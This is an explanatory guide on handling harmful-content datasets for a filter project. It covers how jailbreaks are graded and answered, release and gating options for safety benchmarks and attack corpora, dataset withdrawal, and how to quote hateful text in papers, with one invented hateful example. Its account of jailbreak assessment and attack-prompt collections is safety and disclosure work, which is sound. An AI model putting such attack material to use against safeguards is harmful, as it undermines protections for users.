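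CNAS proposes similar criteria, but would have the US government assess jailbreaks. Besides how widely a jailbreak works and how dangerous its results are, officials would consider whether it keeps working through long conversations and tasks, and how many people can obtain it. They would also reproduce it and test it on other companies' models. The response could be to fix the single weakness, correct the safeguards more broadly, require users to prove their identity, or cut off public access. CNAS says higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but doesn't tie each response to a score.

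These proposals differ mainly in who decides. Developers know their systems best but have a reason to understate the danger. A government can force a company to act, but may overreact, as it arguably did with Fable 5. An independent clearinghouse would avoid both problems if it had enough expertise and money, but none exists yet. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system modelled on the one for software flaws, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A common scale would at least let the parties see where they disagree.

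A scale for cyberattacks would rate some of the partners' prompts far too low. If a prompt gets a chatbot to encourage suicide, the person in danger may be the user who typed it. The chatbot gives no attacker a new ability, so applying Anthropic's first criterion mechanically would put the prompt at CJS-0. The partners should grade self-harm prompts by how severe the reply is and how easily a distressed user could get it by accident, and report the worst ones as urgently as prompts about weapons.

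## Choosing how to release a dataset

The partners can release each part of the dataset in a different form, rather than publishing all 30,000 messages or none. The form affects who can misuse the text and how much of the work other people can check. When in doubt, they should start with the more closed form, because they can widen access later but can't recall what they have already published.

### From full download to written description

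A full download lets anyone retrain the filter, recount the errors and look for problems the developers missed. Golchin and Wetter could show how repetitive AdvBench is only because it is public. Readers can also check a dataset's advertised size. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions with answers from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, labelled for 14 kinds of harm. Its advertised size is 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, but only 99,734 are different, because most pairs were labelled by several people. Ji and colleagues admit that someone could use the data to train a harmful assistant.

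Gated release gives everyone whose access request is approved the same opportunities for checking. How well it keeps others out depends on who approves the requests.

A team can also publish prompts without replies. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released *ClearHarm*, a set of 179 requests for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. They had a Claude model propose requests with no legitimate use, and they offer the set for testing because it is too small for training. Other teams can check whether a filter blocks the requests, but to test a filter that reads replies, they have to generate the replies themselves. Teams that use different models to do so will get scores they can't compare. Leaving out the replies also protects less as helpful-only models improve, because anyone with a capable one can get replies by giving it the published requests.

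Redaction removes dangerous items, or dangerous words within them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent over $200,000 on the multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which test whether a model knows things useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They wanted the questions to be closely related to dangerous knowledge without revealing it, for example by asking about the research that comes before it. They dropped any question that a subject expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on American export controls.

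The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and used them privately to test whether the public ones were a fair substitute. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after the team trained them to forget dangerous knowledge. This is encouraging, but a score of 65% on 122 questions has a margin of error of more than 8 points, so the test could have missed a real difference. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the removed questions. Blanking out words within a message is riskier than dropping the whole message, because a specialist or a good model can often fill in the gaps.

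Another option is a public practice set with a hidden test set. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced such a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. At launch it had about 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official tests, and anyone could download 1,200 of the practice prompts. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer may have trained on the practice prompts. Outsiders can judge the quality of the practice prompts but must trust MLCommons that the hidden ones are as good. Hidden prompts also leak slowly, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the company that runs it. Staff from Meta and Google DeepMind worked on AILuminate, so such a benchmark also needs rules about which contributors can see the hidden half.

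The owner can instead keep all the data and run the tests itself. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran four of its own benchmarks on a model before its release. Outsiders learn the scores but can't check the answer key, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for years. Small developers may also have to wait a long time for a test, or never get one.

If the owner publishes only a written description, as Astroware mostly did with HaloGuard's training data, readers can judge the method but can't count duplicates or wrong labels. Epoch AI points out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that tests of biological risk usually come with example questions that outsiders can analyse. Such examples help, though the owner may have picked the best ones.

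### What seven projects chose

Some projects combine these forms. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a collection from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting weaknesses in AI models. For most weaknesses, the collection gives only the type, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. For a small vetted subset, it adds the attack prompts, the model's replies, variants for different industries and patterns for detecting the attack.

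In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the WildGuardMix dataset to train and test a filter that reads both prompts and replies. They recognised that the dataset could help people create harmful text, and planned to release it behind a terms-of-use agreement. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can troubleshoot virus experiments. It is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

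| Dataset | Size and contents | Access | Licence | Stated aim or concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs; 55% of labels are "unsafe" | Full download | Creative Commons; credit required, no commercial use | Make AI assistants helpful and harmless |
| WildGuardMix | About 92,000 labelled items, some with replies | Form and terms of use | Open Data Commons; credit required | Improve open filters while limiting misuse |
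| WMDP | 4,157 questions in the first version, 3,668 in a later one | Full download without the sensitive questions | MIT; few restrictions | Private tests hold back research on reducing misuse |
| AILuminate | About 24,000 prompts without replies | 1,200 open; other practice prompts on request; half hidden | Creative Commons for the open prompts | Stop developers from training on the test |
| VCT | 322 questions, many with images | On request, for organisations with a record in biosecurity or AI safety | No open licence; export rules apply | Virology help can also aid misuse |
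| ClearHarm | 179 prompts without replies | Full download | None in the announcement | Test attacks on requests that are clearly harmful |
| 0DIN corpus | New version every week; summaries, plus a few complete attacks | Full download | Creative Commons; credit required | Support AI security research |

The VCT is the most restricted dataset, even though its questions about laboratory problems are less alarming than ClearHarm's direct requests for help with weapons. Those requests teach an attacker little on their own, whereas the VCT's answers are valuable because they are hard to find. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that such knowledge often spreads through lab meetings and hallway conversations instead of textbooks. Publishing the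 answers could put some of it online for the first time.

BeaverTails contains answers about weapons and terrorism, but a weak 2023 model wrote them, so they probably give attackers little they don't already have. A British project should still have a specialist screen the dataset before the project downloads it, because one of its categories is child abuse and possessing advice on that subject can be a crime. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) also warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability.

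### The wider pattern

Most open safety datasets have permissive licences. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 58 had the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Only 15 barred commercial use, and another 15 had no licence, which leaves users unsure whether they may copy the data. At least five teams added a licence after the reviewers asked them to.

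The review included only datasets that anyone could download, so it doesn't show how many stay private, but its survey of 29 leading model releases gives some idea. Of the 16 releases that reported numerical safety results, 11 used undisclosed private data, and three of those 11 used only private data.

Some releases since the review ended fall between open and closed, such as 0DIN's corpus and the RAD database, a 2026 collection of attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists tests of the company's model by two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular. Outside testing means the developer isn't the only one grading the model, although it doesn't make the data public. These few examples can't establish a trend, and ClearHarm, also newer than the review, is fully open.

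### How much a gate does

AI2, the research institute behind WildGuard, asks people who want to download the filter for their name, organisation, country, email address and intended use. It automatically grants access to anyone who completes the form and accepts its guidelines, even if they give a false name.

Automatic approval still has some uses. Ordinary crawlers don't fill in forms, and people see a warning before they see the text. The owner also gets addresses to write to if it finds an error or has to withdraw a message. But a form does very little to stop someone who wants to use the data to cause harm. In *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put nearly 11,000 attack records behind a gate that asks for contact details. They acknowledge that gating "reduces but does not eliminate" the risk of misuse.

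Human review can do better if the reviewer checks the answers, for instance by contacting the applicant's institution. But at half an hour per request, 200 requests would take 100 hours. Human review also favours people at well-known institutions, since a reviewer may refuse a capable independent researcher whose background is hard to verify.

Both kinds of gate control who receives the data, but they can't stop those users from passing it on. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved user has a 1% chance of leaking the data. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20), and with 200 users it is 87%. The partners should therefore limit the number of users for their most sensitive data, however carefully they vet each one.

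If a gated dataset's licence requires only credit, an approved user may legally post the whole dataset where anyone can download it. Gated data therefore needs terms that forbid passing it on, and someone has to enforce them. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs for training face recognition. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research. Of 21 online repositories with models trained on it, three repeated that restriction and 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

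Licences mostly restrain people who already want to follow the rules. The company in the running project shouldn't use BeaverTails to train a filter it plans to sell, even though probably nobody would notice.

### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in April 2019, after critics objected on ethical grounds to how the company had collected the photographs and how others were using them. Around the same time, researchers at Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, which contained videos of people on campus. Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. In this sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. That suggests about 270 and 365 uses across all the citing papers in the first full year after withdrawal.

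Some of these researchers had probably started their work before the withdrawal. The sample also covers only published papers, so it misses any use inside companies. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC and appeared after it was taken down.

After MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, its original files were still available from two archives, and five derived datasets contained its images. Peng and colleagues found no copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still supplied its images. Neither dataset's creators did much to tell people to stop using it. Microsoft told a journalist that the "research challenge is over", and the MS-Celeb-1M website was left with only filler text. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking ethics-board rules, but not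 on an official page, and the dataset's website disappeared along with its licence. Someone who found a copy of either dataset's images could easily have missed that the creators had withdrawn the dataset.

A clear notice might not have changed much, since researchers also keep citing retracted papers, but posting one takes almost no effort. If the partners withdraw data, they should keep a page at the original address with the date, the reason, the licence and a list of what users should delete. They should write to everyone who registered and ask websites that host copies to remove them. To withdraw single messages, they can publish the messages' ID numbers without the text.

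Text datasets may be even harder to withdraw because they are small and borrow heavily from one another. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 reused older data. BeaverTails includes prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming collection. WildGuardMix does too, and it also includes 1,888 prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, one of which is WildChat. If someone asks WildChat's creators to delete a conversation, a copy may remain in WildGuardMix. But reuse also has benefits, as the WildGuard filter scored 10.3 points lower on ToxicChat without the prompts from real conversations. The partners' terms should allow derived datasets, provided their creators repeat the restrictions and pass on deletions.

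### What the documentation should say

A dataset's documentation should cover where each message came from, how people labelled it, what is wrong with the data, what users may not do with it and whom to ask for a removal. It must also stay available. Of 38 face datasets that Peng and colleagues tried to trace, none had a permanent identifier, and they couldn't find three. The partners should put the documentation in a public repository that issues permanent identifiers, even if they keep the messages themselves elsewhere.

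Each message needs a record of its provenance, either the original dataset and licence or the model and rule that generated it. Yang and colleagues are unusually candid. They disclose that their database has 94 exact duplicates and no provenance for individual records, and they list the licence as "unknown" while they review their sources. Users can delete the duplicates, but they can't reconstruct where each record came from. The database probably also inherits many near-copies from AdvBench, the source of more than half of the 892 queries it is based on.

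Labelling conditions include who the annotators were, what they were told and paid, how many labelled each message and how often they disagreed. Ji and colleagues report using over 70 college-educated crowdworkers, who agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. They also say that the workers had similar cultural backgrounds, which helps a user in another country decide how far to trust the labels. The partners should publish each annotator's label under a code, not only the majority label, if the annotators have consented and the codes don't make them identifiable.

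The section on known errors should give numbers. Rao and colleagues had people judge whether the prompt and the reply were harmful in a sample of 500 items that GPT-4 had already labelled. The human majority agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the prompts but only 82% of the replies. If that rate holds for all 35,642 replies that GPT-4 labelled, a human majority would disagree with about 6,400 of the labels. The people also disagreed with one another fairly often, so many of these may be hard cases rather than mistakes.

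The partners should state prohibited uses specifically. Peng and colleagues recommend stating whether a ban on commercial use also covers models trained on the data. The partners should also forbid users from training a model to produce abuse, trying to identify the people who wrote the messages, or passing on gated files. For removal requests, a shared address such as the one 0DIN provides is better than a researcher's personal one, which may stop working when the researcher leaves.

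### Release forms for the 30,000 messages

The partners can release their training data as follows, provided that the writers and annotators agreed to it.

| Part of the data | Release form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses written for the project | Full download, after specialists check those about weapons | They show what the filter should allow and give attackers little help |
| Hate speech from public datasets | A list of sources and message numbers | Users get the text under its original licence, without messages deleted since |
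| New hate speech | Form with automatic approval | It is distressing, but adds little to what trolls can already find |
| Invented messages encouraging self-harm | Human review; no passing on | Someone could use them to train a chatbot that encourages suicide |
| Real users' messages | None, unless the users agreed to publication | Removing names may not hide who wrote them |
| Weapons requests without working details | About 150 prompts for testing; the rest by human review | A small set is enough to compare filters |
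| Attack prompts that still work; complete weapons replies | Written description only | The prompts are usable now, and no fix makes the replies safe |

The 3,000-message test set needs a different arrangement. The partners could publish 1,000 invented messages for practice and hide the other 2,000, including all those from real users. Other developers would send their filters to the university, which would run the hidden test and return only the scores. The company sells a competing filter, so it shouldn't run the test. The university should also limit how often each developer can submit, because someone who gets unlimited scores can keep adjusting a filter until it fits the hidden messages.

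If 35% of each set is harmful, the practice set has 350 harmful messages and the hidden set has 700. For a filter that catches about 90% of them, a gap of up to 4 percentage points between the two scores could be due to chance. A larger gap would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice messages. Only the hidden set has real users' messages, so the comparison should leave them out, which makes the 4-point margin somewhat wider.

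Someone has to approve requests and run these tests after the grant ends. The partners should agree on a successor, such as the university's data archive, before they start accepting requests, and set aside money for the work. Otherwise requests will go unanswered, and researchers will be unable to get a dataset that is officially available to them.

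## Quoting harmful text in papers and talks

If the partners give access to the self-harm messages only after human review but print twenty of them in an appendix, anyone reading the paper can see those twenty without review. For each example, the partners need to decide whether to print it and, if so, what to change first.

### When a paper needs an example

One test for whether to include an example is whether readers could judge the claim without it. "The filter caught 90% of hateful messages" rests on a count, so printing a hateful message beside it adds no evidence. If the claim is that a filter mistakes harmless jokes for abuse, readers may doubt that the jokes were harmless, and they need to see one or two. Examples are also useful for showing which borderline messages a labelling rule includes or excludes.

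Kirk and colleagues think the safest course is to print no examples, but accept that some arguments need them. Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing*, give more weight to the need for examples, arguing that general descriptions can't convey hostility and that researchers should report hate speech without understating its severity. The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms says in its policy *Reporting examples* that masking or removing abuse seldom weakens a paper, and it particularly objects to long lists of offensive keywords. These positions are closer than they look, since two or three examples can show how bad the material is and dozens more add very little.

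For replies about weapons, a description is nearly always enough. The partners can write that a specialist judged a reply correct and complete. Readers then have to trust the specialist, but printing the reply would be worse.

### Preview, distance, disclaim and respect

When a paper does need examples, Kirk and colleagues recommend four steps, adapted from journalism.

*Preview* means keeping harmful text off the first page and putting a visible warning at least a page before it.

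*Distance* means making it obvious, even to someone skimming, that the authors did not write the example and don't agree with it. They can print every example in grey, for instance, or put a watermark across it. A watermark also stays visible if someone shares a screenshot of the example without the surrounding explanation.

*Disclaim* matters most for misinformation. Authors who quote a false claim about vaccines and autism should put the correction and a reference right next to it, because seeing a false headline makes people more likely to accept it, even when they know it is false. Hate speech often contains false claims too, for example about crime. Authors should also say where the text came from.

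Out of *respect* for the people the text describes or attacks, authors remove usernames and other identifying details, and avoid repeating insulting terms from the data in their own descriptions.

HarmCheck turns these steps into a checklist, with an opening item on the risks of the whole project. Authors answer each item with a short statement. The partners might fill it in as follows for a paper with six examples.

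| Item | What it asks | The partners' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who could be hurt, and how did the team protect them? | Annotators could skip any message without losing pay and had counselling; readers can skip the examples |
| Preview | Does a visible warning come at least a page before any example? Do later warnings describe the kind of harm? | Warning after the abstract; another above the table of examples, naming hate speech and self-harm |
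| Distance | Can readers tell the examples from the authors' own words? | All six are in one table, in grey, with a watermark |
| Disclaim (optional) | Where did the text come from? Did the authors correct false claims? | Paid writers invented all six; a note corrects a false claim about crime |
| Respect | Did the authors use as few slurs as possible and remove personal details? | Slurs masked; no real user's message quoted |
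| Outsiders (added by the partners) | Could the text help someone do serious damage? | No weapons replies; a specialist checked the paper, appendix and slides |

The last row is necessary because HarmCheck was written for distressing text and has no question about hazardous text.

Kirk and colleagues demonstrate the checklist on three published papers. For an audit of a dataset containing pornography and slurs, the researchers blurred the images and put them in an appendix behind a blank page. They also worked away from shared labs so that nobody else would see their screens. The checklist showed that a second paper, about online rumours, could have stated outright that its examples were false. The other two papers did well, which is unsurprising because they share authors with HarmCheck.

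### Four ways to alter an example

Suppose a paid writer invented this message: "Northerners are lazy bastards. Ring their doorbells at 4 a.m. until they move out." The partners could alter it in four ways.

| Method | Altered example | What a reader can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | "GROUP are lazy INSULTS. Ring their doorbells at 4 a.m. until they move out." | Whether the filter treats this group differently from others |
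| Partial masking | "Northerners are lazy b\*stards. Ring their doorbells at 4 a.m. until they move out." | Very little, for readers who know the word |
| Paraphrase | "People up north never do any work. Keep waking them and they'll leave." | Which words the filter reacted to |
| Removing working details | "Northerners are lazy bastards. (Advice on harassing them removed.)" | Whether the advice would work |

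Placeholders suit a paper about sentence patterns, but they can hide the finding in a paper about bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that the text-scoring models it studied systematically devalue references to minority groups, and readers need to know which groups. The paper limits direct quotation in its main text and puts warnings before the sensitive sections and tables.

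Partial masking is common but inconsistent. Nozza and Hovy surveyed 150 language-processing papers from 2021 and found authors masking one vowel, two letters or nearly the whole word. Some masked the same word in two ways, so a reader could mistake it for two different words. Authors usually masked English profanities but often printed those in other languages in full. Masking causes the most trouble for people reading in a second language, who can't look up a word with letters missing. *Reporting examples* recommends masking the middle letters, which turns "bastard" into "b\*\*\*\*\*d", but that could equally be "blessed". Nozza and Hovy suggest masking only the first vowel, which is the better rule. They also built PROF, a free tool that masks and unmasks 203 profanities in five languages.

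There is little evidence that masking spares readers much. In the closest experiment, Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011, *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*) measured the electrical activity of 24 volunteers' skin as they read aloud two strong swear words and substitutes such as "F-word". The swear words produced a stronger response, although everyone knew what the substitutes meant. But the experiment didn't include slurs, masked spellings or silent reading. Language Log's *Unmasking Slurs* argues that masking impedes serious discussion of the words. That is a good objection for a linguist writing about a slur, but a paper about a filter can usually make its point using a masked spelling.

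Paraphrasing a message protects the person who wrote it, because a reader might find them by searching for an exact quotation. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 health papers that used Twitter. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet, and for 68 of those 81, a search led to at least one of the people quoted.

Light rewording often fails to hide the source of a quotation. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tried to trace quotations in 22 reports about the discussion site Reddit. Reagle found the sources of 38 of 41 verbatim quotations and about 53 of 135 that researchers said they had reworded. Some researchers had only changed punctuation or added an adjective, and others had forgotten to reword a quotation at all, often after several rounds of revision. Reagle also found some posts that their writers had since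 deleted, because an archive had kept copies.

The quotations that stayed hidden mostly came from reports that drew on many forums, or whose authors had reworded heavily and then searched for the reworded text themselves. These searches have to be thorough. One researcher checked every quotation on Google, but Reagle still found 12 of the 17 by limiting the search to Reddit and the year given in the report. For the "disclaim" step, Kirk and colleagues suggest labelling a quotation with its platform and date, but those details can help someone find the post. The partners should leave the date out when a post is sensitive.

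Authors who reword or invent examples can also unintentionally make them fit the argument better than the originals did. *Reporting examples* advises asking a colleague to check for this. The partners should say which examples they reworded and run the filter on the new wording as well, since the score may change.

### Whom the masking protects

Masking a letter in a slur protects readers by making the word a little less blunt. Most readers are still meant to recognize the word, and anyone who needs the original can recover it.

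Removing a detail from weapons instructions protects people who will never read the paper, but it fails if even one capable reader can restore the detail. The partners should cut the whole passage, as they would in a released dataset, instead of replacing a word or number with asterisks. They should also have a specialist try to reconstruct the missing text from everything they plan to publish, including screenshots, code and slides.

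Text about self-harm may put the reader in danger. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* describes Australia's #chatsafe guidelines, under which young people posting about self-harm or suicide should leave out details of methods, even with a warning. The partners should follow the same rule in their paper.

### What content warnings do

The best evidence on warnings is *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023), which pooled the results of 12 studies. Most of these compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't. The table gives the number of studies behind each result, taken from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, and the effects in standard deviations, taken from the meta-analysis's 2022 preprint.

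| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Anxiety beforehand | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings did not make the material less upsetting, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out any meaningful benefit. They made people more anxious while they waited to see it. An effect of 0.43 means that the average person who saw a warning was more anxious than about two-thirds of those who didn't, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Warnings made little difference to how much people understood. Results on avoidance were mixed, and in some circumstances a warning made people more likely to look.

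Bridgland and two other colleagues followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 in daily life, because people in a laboratory may feel obliged to look at material despite a warning. Almost 90% of those who came across a warning online viewed the material anyway, and those with a history of trauma were no more likely to avoid it, according to The Independent's *New research exposes the problem with trigger warnings*. Bridgland told PsyPost that the most common reason for looking was curiosity.

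These findings may not fully apply to research papers. Most of the pooled studies measured Western adults' immediate reactions in a single session. The Mental Elf also notes that the meta-analysis counted only warnings that the material might bring up emotions or memories connected with past experiences. The meta-analysis left out general warnings, such as film age ratings. A warning like "This paper contains examples of hate speech" is arguably closer to an age rating.

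Kirk and colleagues knew that warnings might do some harm but judged, without giving measurements, that the benefits of clear signposting probably outweigh it. If the aim is to reduce distress, the evidence is against their judgment. But a warning can also let readers choose whether to look, which is worth something even if nine in ten do, because the tenth would otherwise have had no choice. Warnings do cause some brief anxiety. Bridgland still uses them in class, and tells students that they won't change how the material makes them feel.

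Readers can choose whether to read the examples only if they can follow the paper without them. A researcher who works on hate-speech filters may belong to a group that the examples attack, and shouldn't have to read them to keep up with the field. The partners' warning should therefore be specific, like the ones they give annotators: "Table 3 contains six hateful or self-harm messages. The text can be understood without it." A specific warning may also arouse less curiosity than a vague mention of sensitive content.

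An audience can't skip a slide the way a reader can skip a page, so a speaker should announce the examples in advance, put them on a separate slide after a blank one, and not read them aloud. Slides also end up online, often without the speaker's comments.

### Harassment of authors

Publishing can put researchers at risk. Kirk and colleagues list death threats, faked pornography, the publication of home addresses and other personal details, and "swatting", in which a hoax call sends armed police to someone's house.

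The guidance describes two cases from 2021. After a paper on gender bias appeared at NeurIPS, its lead author, Hannah Rose Kirk, faced a wave of misogynistic attacks on Twitter. The other paper, on online misogyny, appeared at an ACL conference. Its authors included Leon Derczynski, who also co-wrote the guidance. People abused them by name, published their personal details, complained to their funders and filed freedom of information requests to waste their time. Politicians attacked them and their institution, and national newspapers ran hostile opinion pieces. The guidance draws on first-hand experience, but two cases can't show how common such campaigns are.

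Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to tell their institution's press and legal staff before publication that harassment is possible, and to find out whether the institution has a procedure for protecting them. Researchers should also remove personal phone numbers and email addresses from the web, and be selective about interviews, checking what a journalist has published before agreeing to talk. Kirk and colleagues add that some criticism of such research will be legitimate even when it is heated, so the partners shouldn't treat every angry email as an attack.

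All of this is easy if the partners do it a month ahead and much harder once the messages start arriving. They should also agree on who will answer the press, so that it doesn't fall to the most junior author, and ask annotators before thanking them by name. A British university has to answer freedom of information requests, while its commercial partner generally doesn't, so the university should decide in advance who will handle them and which parts of the dataset it has legal grounds to withhold.
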